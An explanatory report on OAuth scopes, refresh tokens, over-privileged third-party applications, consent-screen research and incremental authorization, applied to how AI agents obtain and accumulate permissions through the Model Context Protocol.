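# OAuth scopes, incremental authorization and consent phishing as precedents for AI agent permissions

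## How does one consent screen create lasting access?

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give an application limited access to their account with another service without sharing the account's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the current version, OAuth 2.0, in October 2012. Most people know OAuth from the page where a provider such as Google or Microsoft lists the permissions an application has requested, with a button to allow them. The user sees this page for a few seconds, but the resulting access can last for months because of what the provider stores and issues after the click.

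### The password problem

Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's photos or contacts would commonly ask for their password and sign in as them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012), the core text of the standard, lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password for later use, typically in clear text. It had full access to the account, and the owner could not limit which data it reached or for how long. To cut off one application, the owner had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. A breach of any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor, adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can open accounts at unrelated services.

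OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each application. The user signs in only at the provider, which gives the application a token, a string that represents specific permissions for a set period. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning the customer's password. Hardt and colleagues point out that, because applications no longer handle sign-in, the provider can add a second factor or drop passwords altogether without requiring changes to any application.

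OAuth involves four parties. The *resource owner*, called "the user" from here on, is whoever can grant access, usually a person. The *client* is the application that requests access. It can run on a phone, in a browser or in a data center. The *authorization server* signs the user in, shows the consent screen and issues tokens. The *resource server* holds the data and checks the token on every request. One company often runs both servers, and a single authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers, such as mail, calendar and file storage.

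### From the click to the calendar

Suppose an AI assistant on the web offers to plan someone's week and needs to read their calendar. Its developer has already registered it with the calendar provider's authorization server. The server gave it an identifier, which is public, and recorded the redirect address, the web address to which the browser will return. With the protections now standard, the exchange goes like this:

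1. The assistant generates a long random string, the *code verifier*, and keeps it. It then sends the user's browser to the authorization server with its identifier, the permission it is requesting (read the calendar), its redirect address and a scrambled form of the verifier, the *code challenge*.
2. The authorization server signs the user in, or recognizes a session that is already open, and shows the consent screen.
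3. The user approves. The server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an *authorization code* attached. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a life of ten minutes at most.
4. The assistant's own server sends the code and the original verifier straight to the authorization server, bypassing the browser. The authorization server checks both and returns an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
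5. The assistant requests next week's events from the calendar service and attaches the access token. The service checks that the token is still valid and covers this request, then returns the events.

OAuth sends a code through the browser instead of the access token because web addresses can leak through browser histories and the headers that browsers send to other sites. A leaked code is of little use by itself, whereas a leaked access token would give immediate access to the calendar. OAuth 2.0 included a shortcut, the implicit flow, that put the access token directly into the return address. Hardt and colleagues have removed it from OAuth 2.1.

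The redirect address controls where the code goes. Hardt describes an attack in which someone alters this address in an otherwise genuine request and gets a victim to follow the link. The victim sees a normal consent screen for an application they trust and approves it, and the browser then delivers the code to the attacker. To prevent this, the authorization server compares the address in the request with the one on file. OAuth 2.0 let some clients register only part of an address, which gave attackers a chance to manipulate the rest. The 2.1 draft requires an exact match, apart from the port number when an application on the user's own device receives the reply.

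PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code itself, by tying it to the client that asked for it. This is the job of the verifier and the challenge:

$$\text{challenge} = \text{BASE64URL}(\text{SHA256}(\text{verifier}))$$

SHA-256 is a hash function that is infeasible to reverse. The authorization server stores the challenge alongside the code. When a client redeems the code, the server hashes the client's verifier and compares the result with the stored challenge. An attacker who has read the original request and stolen the code still can't redeem it, because they can't recover the verifier from the challenge. The same check stops code injection, in which an attacker inserts a stolen code into their own session with a legitimate client so that the client links the victim's data to the attacker's account. The verifier from the attacker's session does not match the challenge stored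 with the victim's code. PKCE was designed for phone and desktop apps, but Hardt and colleagues note that web applications with well-guarded secrets are open to injection too.

Neither safeguard tests whether the client is honest. A malicious assistant that is properly registered passes every check, because its redirect address matches and it generated the verifier itself. Only the provider's control over who may register and the user's reading of the consent screen can keep it from accessing the calendar.

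PKCE was added to the 2012 framework later as an extension, and OAuth 2.1 requires it, with a narrow exception for clients that have their own credentials and another defense against injection. OAuth 2.1 is mostly a consolidation that gathers a decade of amendments and drops features that proved unsafe. One dropped feature, which Hardt had included mainly for migrating older systems, had users type their passwords into the application. OAuth 2.0 and its amendments remain in force until the IETF publishes OAuth 2.1 as a standard. Draft 16, dated September 3, 2026, was still a working-group document, with a December 2026 milestone for sending it to the IETF's steering group for approval.

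### Consent, grant and tokens

People tend to run together four things that come out of this exchange.

| | What it is | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user's decision on the screen | Nowhere; it is an event |
| Grant | The standing record that this user allowed this client these permissions | With the authorization server |
| Access token | The credential for each request, usually short-lived | With the client, which shows it to the resource server |
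| Refresh token | The longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens | With the client, which shows it only to the authorization server |

The word "grant" has two meanings in OAuth. In Hardt's text, an "authorization grant" is the credential that the client exchanges for a token, such as the one-time code. This report uses "grant" to mean the lasting record. Hardt and colleagues also use it this way in the OAuth 2.1 draft, where they require the authorization server to confirm that the grant behind a refresh token "is still active".

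One approval can create lasting access because an assistant can use a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Suppose a user approves an assistant's access to their calendar, and the access token lasts an hour. When the calendar service rejects the expired token, the assistant sends its refresh token to the authorization server. The server checks that the token belongs to this client and that the grant is still valid, then returns a new access token. The user sees no consent screen and doesn't need to be present. The assistant can repeat this for weeks or months, for as long as the authorization server allows, because OAuth leaves the lifetime of a refresh token up to that server. The one-hour expiry limits the damage if an access token leaks, but it does very little to limit the assistant's own access.

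Refreshing a token cannot add permissions beyond those the user approved. The client may request the same permissions or fewer, so a sensible client can hold a token with less access than the user approved. Refresh tokens are optional. A client without one has to send the browser through authorization again, but Hardt and colleagues describe how the server may use a cookie and the earlier grant to make the repeat visit easier. They advise against skipping the user's involvement unless the server can be sure of the client's identity, because anyone can copy a public identifier.

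### Scope, audience and bearer

A *scope* is a named permission, written as a short string such as "calendar.read". Each authorization server defines its own strings, and there is no central registry. A client can request several scopes at once, and each adds to the access. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it must then tell the client what it granted. Jones and Hardt (2012) note in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6750), a companion to Hardt's text with the same main title, that scope values are for programs to read and not for display to users. The provider therefore describes the scopes in its own words on the consent screen. The choice on that screen can be no more precise than the scopes the provider has defined. If the only calendar scope covers the whole calendar, no client can request access to "this week only". A scope takes effect only where the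 resource server enforces it.

A token's *audience*, the resource server for which the authorization server issued it, is a separate limit. Suppose a mail service and a calendar service trust the same authorization server, and the mail service accepts any genuine token from it. Someone holding a calendar token may then be able to access the mail. Jones and Hardt call this token redirect, and their remedy is for the authorization server to write the intended recipient into the token. Checking scope alone may not prevent the problem, since two services can use the same scope name, such as "read", for different permissions. The 2.1 draft still only recommends audience restriction, but where an authorization server applies it, Hardt and colleagues require the resource server to check every request and refuse a token meant for another service.

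Most OAuth access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any party in possession of them can use as fully as any other. The holder does not have to prove possession of a secret key, so the calendar service cannot distinguish the assistant from someone who copied its token. Jones and Hardt therefore require encryption whenever a token is sent, and recommend lifetimes of an hour or less. Hardt and colleagues also recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a client that can prove it knows a particular secret. Refresh tokens already have some of this protection. The authorization server ties each one to its client, and a client that has its own credentials must present them when it refreshes, so a thief would need to steal both the refresh token and the credentials.

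### Access with and without a user

The calendar assistant has *delegated* access, meaning it acts for the one user who approved it. It can do only what both the token's scopes and that user's own permissions allow. If a junior employee approves an assistant that can "read calendars", it can read the calendars that employee can open, but not the managing director's unless the director has shared it. Hardt and colleagues describe the intent as giving the client fewer privileges than the user has.

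OAuth also lets a client act on its own behalf, through what Hardt calls the client credentials grant. The client authenticates to the authorization server with its own secret or key and receives an access token, without a browser, authorization code or consent screen. Hardt restricts this grant to clients that can keep their credentials secret, and to resources that the client controls or that someone has "previously arranged with the authorization server". The standard doesn't specify how to make that arrangement.

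In a workplace suite, the arrangement is usually an administrator's approval, which gives the client *application-level* access. The second limit then no longer applies, because the token isn't tied to an individual user. An assistant with application-level permission to read calendars can read every calendar in the company, including those of people who don't know the assistant exists, unless the provider offers a way to narrow the permission. Hardt advises against issuing a refresh token here, and the client doesn't need one because it can use its own credentials to request a new access token at any time.

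An administrator's approval may grant either delegated or application-level access. Administrators can often approve delegated access for a whole workforce at once, which spares employees the consent screen but leaves each token tied to one person's permissions. Anyone reviewing an AI assistant's access needs to know which kind the administrator approved, since the permission may have much the same name in both cases.

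### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often through other software. Many agents reach that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an MCP connection uses OAuth, the roles carry over almost directly. The MCP client, the part of the AI application that makes the connection, is the OAuth client. The MCP server, which offers the tools or data, is the resource server. An authorization server still signs the user in and issues the tokens, and the user still sees a consent screen. However, a model now chooses which requests the client makes with its token. Standards writers are still working out how to handle this, and the OAuth group's July 2026 meeting materials list talks on use cases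 and gaps in agent authorization (IETF, 2026). The mapping is more complicated when an MCP server passes work on to another company's service, because the server is then both a resource server to the AI application and an OAuth client to the other company.

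## Why do applications ask for more access than they need?

The scopes that providers define and developers request are often broader than a feature requires, mostly for ordinary engineering and commercial reasons.

### Scopes that don't fit the feature

Sometimes the developer has no narrower option. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) gives the example of WellyBox, an application that collects receipts from a user's email for expense claims. WellyBox needs only a few attachments, but the narrowest scope in Google's list that lets an outside service read Gmail message bodies in the background covers every message in the mailbox, plus the settings. No scope is limited to receipts or to mail from one sender. Google has narrower scopes for add-ons inside Gmail, but they work only while the add-on is running.

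The gap is wider on GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. An OAuth application that only needs to read one private repository has to request a scope called `repo`. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines it as full access to public and private repositories, including writing code. The scope also covers some resources belonging to the user's organization. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that developers can't currently limit source code access to reading. GitHub encourages them to build a GitHub App instead, a different kind of integration with finer-grained permissions.

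Other scopes fit well. Google offers one for Drive, its file storage service, that covers only the files a person uses with the application.

| Feature | Narrowest suitable scope | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Collect receipts from Gmail in the background | `gmail.readonly` | Reading all other mail and the settings |
| Read the code in one private GitHub repository | `repo` | Changing code there and in the user's other repositories |
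| Send email from a Gmail account | `gmail.send` | Sending any message to anyone, but no reading |
| Edit a few chosen Drive files | `drive.file` | Deleting those files, but no access to others |

Providers can't easily close these gaps. Li and colleagues point out that doing so means changing interfaces while keeping existing applications working, and that applications' needs vary too much for each need to have its own scope. For example, WellyBox looks for receipts and the travel planner TripIt looks for bookings. Google did add a scope for one common need, which lets an application see only when someone is free or busy on their calendar.

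Offering many scopes doesn't guarantee that applications will request narrow ones either. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 300 distinct permissions among applications for Microsoft 365. `User.Read` lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profile of everyone in the organization. The paper also found that few applications use Microsoft's resource-specific consent, which can confine an application to a single team or chat in Teams.

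### Why developers ask for more anyway

*The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 100 Drive applications and found that 76 requested access to the user's whole Drive, though 64 of those 76 didn't need it. Coarse scopes can't explain these unnecessary requests, because Drive already had a per-file scope at the time.

Applications ask for more access than they need partly because developers request permissions in advance. A developer who asks for everything at the start doesn't have to go back to each user when a new feature ships or when someone first tries an optional one. The scheduling company Cronofy gives an example in *Why do you need access to my Google Drive?* Cronofy needs Drive access only to attach files to calendar events. It wanted to let users opt in, but every alternative it found required more than one application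 and more powerful scopes, so it asks everyone. The excess is small because Cronofy requests the per-file scope, but the same reasoning applied to a whole-Drive scope would expose far more. Permissions can also accumulate over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request additional scopes for new features and never give up old ones when they retire a feature.

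Developers also worry that each extra prompt will make some users give up. *Security Best Practices*, the official guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), recommends that servers request related scopes together to reduce the number of prompts. Broad requests can also put users off. In a survey of 100 people by Li and colleagues, 42.5% said they were unlikely to grant Zoom full access to their calendar, compared with 12% for access restricted to Zoom meetings. Google also advises developers that people more readily grant limited, clearly described scopes. Bundling permissions therefore replaces several small risks of refusal with one larger risk. The survey measured stated intentions and the guidance is design advice, so neither shows how many people abandon real prompts.

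Developers ask for too much access largely because they have little to lose by it. On an all-or-nothing screen, anyone who wants the application has to accept the whole list, and if the extra access later leaks, the user suffers most of the damage. Full access can also save work. With Drive's per-file scope, users have to choose files through Google's own interface, whereas full access lets the developer build a custom file browser. Harkous and colleagues found 16 applications that needed only the per-file scope but requested full access as well, which made the narrow scope pointless. They suggest that the developers were either incompetent or trying to mislead users, but it's impossible to tell which from a list of permissions.

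### How common is the excess?

The 64% figure from Harkous and colleagues comes from a random selection of applications featured in Google's Chrome Web Store in May 2015. The researchers connected each application to a test account, recorded the scopes it requested and used its functions to work out which scopes it needed. They counted an application as over-privileged only if it could have used a less demanding scope or no file scope. The result is old, but it covers excess access that developers could have avoided with the scopes available at the time.

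Li and colleagues found that 50 of 62 applications (81%) from the Google Workspace Marketplace had more access than they needed. This doesn't show that the problem grew, because they used a stricter standard. They compared each application's access with the data its feature needs, whether or not Google offers a scope that narrow. By that standard, WellyBox takes too much even if it requests the best scope available. Two of the researchers independently inferred each application's needs from its description, then settled their disagreements. The team was also building a tool to filter the data applications receive, which may have inclined them toward a narrow definition of need.

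In a follow-up, Li and colleagues wrote tighter permissions for each of 218 applications from the marketplaces of Google, Slack, GitHub and the project tracker Trello. They could filter out irrelevant items for 161 applications and restrict the types of action for 176. Only six needed access to the user's data at times that neither the user nor a schedule determined, such as when a colleague submits new code for testing. Most of the applications could therefore have worked with limits on when they reached the data. Scopes limit what an application may reach, but an ordinary OAuth token lets the client choose when to reach it for as long as the access lasts.

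The hardest part of studying Microsoft 365 applications was finding out what permissions they request. Longo and colleagues listed 8,232 add-ins in September 2025, but even after combining store data, test installations and records from their university, they had both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 applications. They grouped these by function into 24 topics and used three statistical methods to find applications whose permissions differed from those of their peers. All three methods flagged 139 applications, or 13%. Vacation Tracker, which manages paid leave, had permission to change every calendar in the organization. Officely, a desk-booking tool, requested permission to delete chat messages across the organization.

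The 13% measures unusual permissions, not the share of applications that ask for too much. When every application in a category asks for too much, none of them looks unusual. The statistical methods missed two notification tools that requested access to read Teams conversations, because similar tools request it too. They also flagged Brochesia, a remote-support application, because it used narrow resource-specific permissions that most others don't use. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged applications by hand and reported excessive or hard-to-justify permissions in six, but their descriptions clearly support that finding for only four. They did not observe how the applications used their permissions.

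In their AI categories, almost 40% of translation applications requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. Around a fifth of AI meeting assistants requested more than ten. Differences in features may explain some of this variation, but the translation figures suggest that an AI product can be useful with very little access.

Studies of MCP connectors have mostly measured what the software can do, not whether it requests unnecessary OAuth scopes. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP plugins and found network functions in 1,438 and system functions in 1,237. Many of those plugins presumably need these functions, as a weather connector needs the network. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) comes closer to addressing excess access. It reports that GitHub's official MCP server offered more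 than 90 tools, and that most AI applications gave users no easy way to enable only a safe subset. Almost all of the applications also picked up new tools automatically when a server added them. An agent can therefore gain capabilities after the user has approved the connection, without any new scope, if the existing token already covers the new tool.

### What people understand when they consent

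Broad requests would matter less if people noticed and refused them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people did so on phones that listed an application's permissions just before installation and let users either accept them all or cancel. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install applications. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed, and only 3% of the online group answered all three comprehension questions correctly. An all-or-nothing OAuth screen also requires people to accept a whole list of permissions before they can get what they want. But the study's percentages can't be applied to a Google or Microsoft consent screen today, because it dealt with phone functions such as the camera and text messages,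 and Android has since moved to asking when an application first uses a permission.

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users about OAuth access in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*. They then had 214 of them install a browser extension that showed the applications connected to their own accounts. Of the 143 who had at least one third-party application beyond simple sign-in, 49% had been unaware that at least one of the applications they were asked about could access their account data, and 61% considered at least one individual permission unnecessary. One participant recalled of the consent screen, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

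Participants were more concerned about applications seeing their personal information than about applications that could change their calendar or delete their email, though the latter permissions are more dangerous. Balash and colleagues suggest this is because people extend their trust in Google to whatever connects to it. That is plausible, but the support is thin, since only a handful of participants said so. The sample was younger than the general population. Participants also judged permissions they had granted months earlier, on average, so the study is good evidence of what people know about their existing grants, but it can't show how carefully they read the screen at the time.

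By contrast, between 91% and 97% of participants in the survey by Li and colleagues understood that the conventional requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking application Notability would give full access to the data concerned. However, they were answering questions about a permission screen, not trying to join a meeting or book a trip. Together with the Android results, this suggests that people can understand a plainly worded permission when something directs them to it, and that they more often overlook permissions than misunderstand them.

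In experiments with 210 people, Harkous and colleagues found that pointing out an application's unneeded permissions failed to deter users from installing it. Showing users what the application could infer from their own files, such as whom they worked with most, was on average twice as effective as the existing screen. All of these studies concern applications with a largely fixed purpose. Deciding whether to connect an AI agent is harder, because permission to edit files covers any edits the model later makes.

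### How MCP's guidance describes the damage

The Model Context Protocol guidance describes an attacker who obtains an access token from a log or a computer's memory. The server had advertised every scope it supports and the client had requested them all, so the token gives access to files, databases and administrative functions, whereas a narrow token would confine the attacker to one of these. Stealing a single broad token, like the "Allow All" grant in the Vercel breach, lets an attacker reach unrelated systems and use high-risk tools without triggering another prompt.

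Revoking a stolen all-purpose token is also more disruptive, because it stops every workflow that depends on the token. If each log entry shows the same catch-all scope, investigators can't use the scope to work out which operation the user meant to allow. The guidance adds that some users will reject an excessive list of scopes outright, and that organizations that don't measure scope requests come to regard broad ones as normal.

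It names six common design mistakes:

- publishing every possible scope in `scopes_supported`, the list that tells clients what they can request
- using wildcard or catch-all scopes such as `*`, `all` or `full-access`
- bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts
- returning the full catalog of scopes whenever a request lacks permission
- changing what a scope means without marking a new version
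- treating the scopes in a token as sufficient, without the server's own authorization checks

The last mistake can undo good work on the others, since a token's scopes don't establish that this user may edit this particular file.

The guidance also contains a default that works against its own advice. If a server's first refusal doesn't list the scopes a client needs, the client requests everything in `scopes_supported`. The stated reason is that a general-purpose MCP client doesn't know enough about each service to choose, so the authorization server and the user should decide during consent. That is sensible if the server publishes a short list. If it publishes all its scopes, the decision is left to users at the consent prompt, where the Android study found that few paid attention.

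### What app review can and can't fix

Google mainly discourages developers from requesting broad access by making the review more demanding. It classes scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. Drive's per-file scope is non-sensitive, sending Gmail is sensitive, and reading a whole mailbox or Drive is restricted. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a basic identity check takes two to three business days, while review takes about ten business days for sensitive scopes and about six weeks for restricted ones. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the developer must explain why narrower scopes won't do and provide a video of the consent process and of each requested scope in use. The application must also belong to a permitted category. If the data passes through a third-party server, an outside assessor must check the application's security every year, at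 a price that the developer and assessor agree on.

Google's review process discourages over-asking, which otherwise has few consequences for developers. A developer who can manage with Drive's per-file scope avoids weeks of review and an assessor's bill. Reviewers also press developers to narrow their requests. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers whose users only upload, download or delete specific files to drop the broad Drive scopes, and requires evidence before allowing an exception. An application that only sends email can't keep the scope for full mailbox access either.

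However, review can't provide a narrower scope where none exists. WellyBox could pass every check and still be able to read all of a user's mail. That helps explain why Li and colleagues found so much excess access in Google's own marketplace. The classes also reflect how much data a scope exposes better than what an application could do with it. Permission to send email as the user is only "sensitive", so on its own it doesn't trigger the yearly security assessment, although an agent that sends the wrong message can do serious harm.

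Verification also has gaps. Google exempts applications for personal use, testing and internal use within an organization. An unverified application that requests sensitive or restricted scopes can gain up to 100 users, who see a warning first. The cap limits mass abuse but offers a company little protection against an attacker who wants only one executive's mailbox. Scrutiny may be even lighter on other platforms. *Beyond the Scope* (2025), a study of add-ons for team workspaces, notes that installing one in a personal workspace typically involves no vetting. In Microsoft 365, each organization's administrator makes the decision and may have little information to base it on. When Longo and colleagues compared three ways of installing the same Wikipedia add-in, only the Teams route gave any information about permissions beforehand.

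Approval also rests on what the developer has declared and demonstrated. Google forbids developers to use data from its Workspace services to train general-purpose AI models, but for verification it accepts a public statement that the application follows Google's limits on data use. The yearly assessment tests whether the developer can store data securely and delete it on request. Neither step monitors what the application does with each token afterwards.

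This kind of review is harder for general-purpose agents. A reviewer can see that a PDF converter doesn't need access to a whole Drive, because it does only one thing. An assistant that offers to handle "anything in your files" has features that could justify almost every scope. Google already requires more from task automation platforms, whose demonstration videos must show several workflows and which way user data moves. But a video can show only the workflows the developer chose to record, and an agent may create a different one for each request.

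## Does asking for permissions only when needed help?

Long lists of permissions are hard to judge partly because they appear before the user has tried the application. Under *incremental authorization*, the client starts with few or no permissions and asks for each additional one when the user reaches a feature that needs it. The user then sees a short request whose purpose is fairly clear. Evidence from phones suggests that many people do make a decision when asked this way. But the method controls only when access begins, so a permission that an agent obtains for one task stays available for the next.

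### How Google combines scopes

Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications* gives the example of an application that lets people find local events, rate videos of them and add them to a calendar. The application may need no scopes when someone signs in. It requests a YouTube scope when that person first rates a video and a calendar scope when they first save an event, so someone who only browses grants neither.

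If each approval produced its own tokens, the developer would have to store them all and pick the right one for every request. The client can avoid this by adding `include_granted_scopes=true` to the authorization request. Google then returns a code that the client exchanges for one access token covering the new scope and everything the user granted before. The refresh token covers the same scopes.

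The set of granted scopes can be wider than users expect because Google merges scopes across all the clients in a developer's project. If someone approves one scope in the desktop version of an application and another in the phone version, the combined authorization includes both. Revocation also applies to the whole set, so a client that revokes a combined token to give up calendar access loses YouTube access as well.

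A combined token is convenient, but anyone who steals it gets access to everything the user has ever approved for that application. The token still lacks scopes for features the user never tried.

### Approving part of a request

Google has also moved away from the all-or-nothing screen. Dawes (2018), in *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs*, announced that people would be able to grant or deny each permission in its own dialog. The version in Google's *How to handle granular permissions* instead puts checkboxes on a single screen, so someone can let a productivity application handle their calendar but not their email. The checkboxes appear when a client requests several scopes beyond basic sign-in details, or combines sign-in with at least one other scope. If a client requests just one scope, the user approves or refuses it as a whole.

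The client has to check which scopes it received and switch off the features that depend on the missing ones. Google allows it to ask for those scopes again only once the user has clearly shown that they want to use the feature that needs them. Otherwise, a client could wear people down by repeating a request they have refused.

Workplace applications are exempt if an administrator has marked them as trusted or given them authority across the whole organization. The choice has been spreading to other products. Google (2025) introduced it for scripts and add-ons in Workspace, so a person can let a script open their spreadsheets but not their forms. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used to let clients request a subset of their scopes but gave users no way to narrow the request further. Cloudflare's *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* uses MCP servers to illustrate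 the problem, since a server might request broad permissions merely because an agent could in theory use them all.

Rana and Azad (2021), two product managers at Google, announced a screen that lets users approve a single-scope request with one tap, and reported that it raises consent rates for applications that use incremental authorization. That gives developers a reason to adopt incremental authorization, but a higher consent rate doesn't mean that users are making better decisions.

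### The expired IETF draft

Denniss (2020) tried to make Google's practice an IETF standard with the draft *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization*. The draft expired in November 2020, but it addressed several problems that have since arisen in MCP.

One problem is impersonation. A web server can prove its identity with a secret, so the authorization server can safely return the scopes that the user granted it earlier. Many phone applications have only a public identifier, which an impostor could use to request one harmless scope and receive every scope the user had granted the real application. Denniss therefore bars `include_granted_scopes` for clients that can be impersonated. Such a client requests only the new scope, then presents its existing refresh token when it exchanges the authorization code. The authorization server merges the two grants after checking that the refresh token is still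 valid and belongs to the same client and user.

Denniss would also let an authorization server reject a request for being too broad, with the error `overbroad_scope`. A provider could refuse to show a screen that asks for mail and calendar together, because its users should decide about each in context. The provider would then decide whether apps must ask for permissions separately, while Google's version leaves that to developers, who have little to lose by asking for too much, as the previous section showed.

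Under the draft, a client keeps its existing grant when the user refuses an addition, and it shouldn't immediately repeat the request, which could cause "an infinite denial loop". Denniss also raises a drawback of short consent screens: people may think the list shows everything the application can do. Someone who sees only "edit files" may forget that the same client can already read their mail. Denniss suggests listing earlier permissions too, provided that nobody can impersonate the client.

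### What happened when phones began to ask

Android offers the best evidence on how people respond to permission requests in context. Version 6.0 replaced the list of permissions shown at installation, which Felt and colleagues had studied. Since then, apps have had to request access to the microphone, location and other sensitive resources while the person is using the app, and the person can refuse a request and still use the app.

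For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified the software on 36 people's phones to record when applications used protected data, and then interviewed them. At least 80% would have liked to block at least one request, and participants considered over a third of the requests invasive.

In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues examined what people did once they could refuse individual permissions. For six weeks, 157 people in the United States used their own phones as usual. A research app detected when they granted or denied a permission and asked for their reasons right after, up to three times a day. To avoid making participants more cautious, the researchers presented the project as a study of how people use apps and didn't mention privacy until the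 final survey.

Participants accepted 84% of requests. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for calendar access to 23% for microphone access. Whether people granted or refused a permission, one of their main considerations was whether the application should need it. Asking in context is meant to make that easier to judge. People also commonly refused because they knew they could change the setting later.

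Participants approved some permissions reluctantly. When Bonné and colleagues asked on the spot, participants were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted. In the final survey, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of the access they were asked about. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the final survey included applications installed before the study and described particular data, such as the pictures on the phone, instead of naming the permission. Still, the result is consistent with the second thoughts that Balash and colleagues found among Google users.

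In a much larger study, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, following each person for 30 days. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected. They denied 15.4% of requests from applications that gave no explanation and 7.1% from those that did, but only 15% of applications gave one. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for country, privacy attitudes and other factors.

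The effect of explanations may be smaller than it looks. Some applications show their own explanation first and trigger Android's prompt only if the user agrees, so users who refuse at that stage aren't counted as denials. Cao and colleagues recorded these earlier screens to measure the problem. Explanations can also be persuasive without being true. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android applications in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

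These studies show that people distinguish between requests when they get the chance. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to early or late prompts, so they don't show how much the timing itself improved decisions.

However, a user's first answer doesn't always match what they want later. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) compared people's first answers with what they wanted when the same application used the same permission in other circumstances. Treating the first answer as final went against their wishes about one time in seven. Applications use sensitive permissions so often that this error rate produced thousands of privacy violations per person per day. Participants denied 60% of requests on average, compared with 16% in the study by Bonné and colleagues. At least part of the gap is probably because the researchers also asked about later uses,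 which ordinary Android prompts don't cover. OAuth scopes have the same weakness, since the user's answer on the consent screen covers every later use.

### How MCP asks for more

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 28, 2026 revision) calls its form of incremental authorization the *step-up authorization flow*. For example, an agent might connect to a company's file server to summarize some reports and later try to correct one.

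1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses with status 401, which means that authorization is required, and names the scope `files:read`.
2. The client sends the user to the authorization server to approve that scope. It receives a token and the agent reads the reports.
3. The user asks the agent to correct a figure. The client sends the edit with its existing token, and the server refuses with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope this operation needs, `files:write`.
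4. The client combines the scopes it has requested before with those in the new challenge, and starts authorization again with both.
5. The user approves, and the client receives a new token that covers reading and writing.
6. The client retries the edit. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the client treats the failure as permanent.

The fourth step is a union of sets:

$$S_{\text{next}} = S_{\text{requested before}} \cup S_{\text{challenge}} = \{\text{files:read}\} \cup \{\text{files:write}\}$$

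This resembles an approach that Denniss described as possible with plain OAuth 2.0, in which the client keeps its own record of scopes and asks for all of them each time. A server should name every scope an operation needs in one challenge, so that the user doesn't face two or three consent screens for one edit. It can choose the scopes based on the details of the request, so changing a draft can require different scopes from changing a signed contract. A client that acts on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may abandon the request.

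On Android, people usually see a permission request just after tapping something themselves, but in MCP the model chooses the operation that triggers the refusal, possibly several steps into a task and while the user is doing something else. The user may therefore have no expectation against which to judge the request, and expectations strongly influenced the decisions that Cao and colleagues recorded. The server can attach a description to its refusal, but the example in the specification, "File write permission required for this operation", names the permission and not the reason the agent needs it. If the client showed which file would be changed and why, users would have more information for judging the request.

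### Starting with everything

Step-up depends on the first request being small. If the server's first challenge names no scopes and the client falls back on requesting everything in `scopes_supported`, the request is only as small as that list. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic functions, with the rest left for later challenges. But a developer could easily assume from the field's name that it should list every scope the server supports, and the client would then request them all at the start.

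Suppose the file server lists `files:read`, `files:write` and `files:delete`, but leaves the scope out of its first challenge. The client then asks for all three, even if the user only wants a summary. If the user approves, the agent can edit and delete files without triggering another challenge because it already has every scope. The omission therefore disables incremental authorization for the whole connection. If the authorization server offers checkboxes on the consent screen, the user can decline the scopes that the summary doesn't need.

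### Permissions that only grow

Even with a careful server, the union rule only adds scopes. Suppose, after correcting the report, the agent finds a duplicate file and tries to delete it.

| What the agent does | Scope in the challenge | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reads reports | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Corrects a figure | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Deletes a duplicate | `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` |

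Incremental authorization does not remove a scope when the task that needed it ends. If the user approves each request, an agent that gained permission to delete reports for one task can still delete them the next day, when it is only summarizing them. After enough varied tasks, the agent may hold nearly the same access it could have requested at the start. The user has at least seen a reason for each permission, and the token was less useful to a thief before the agent accumulated them.

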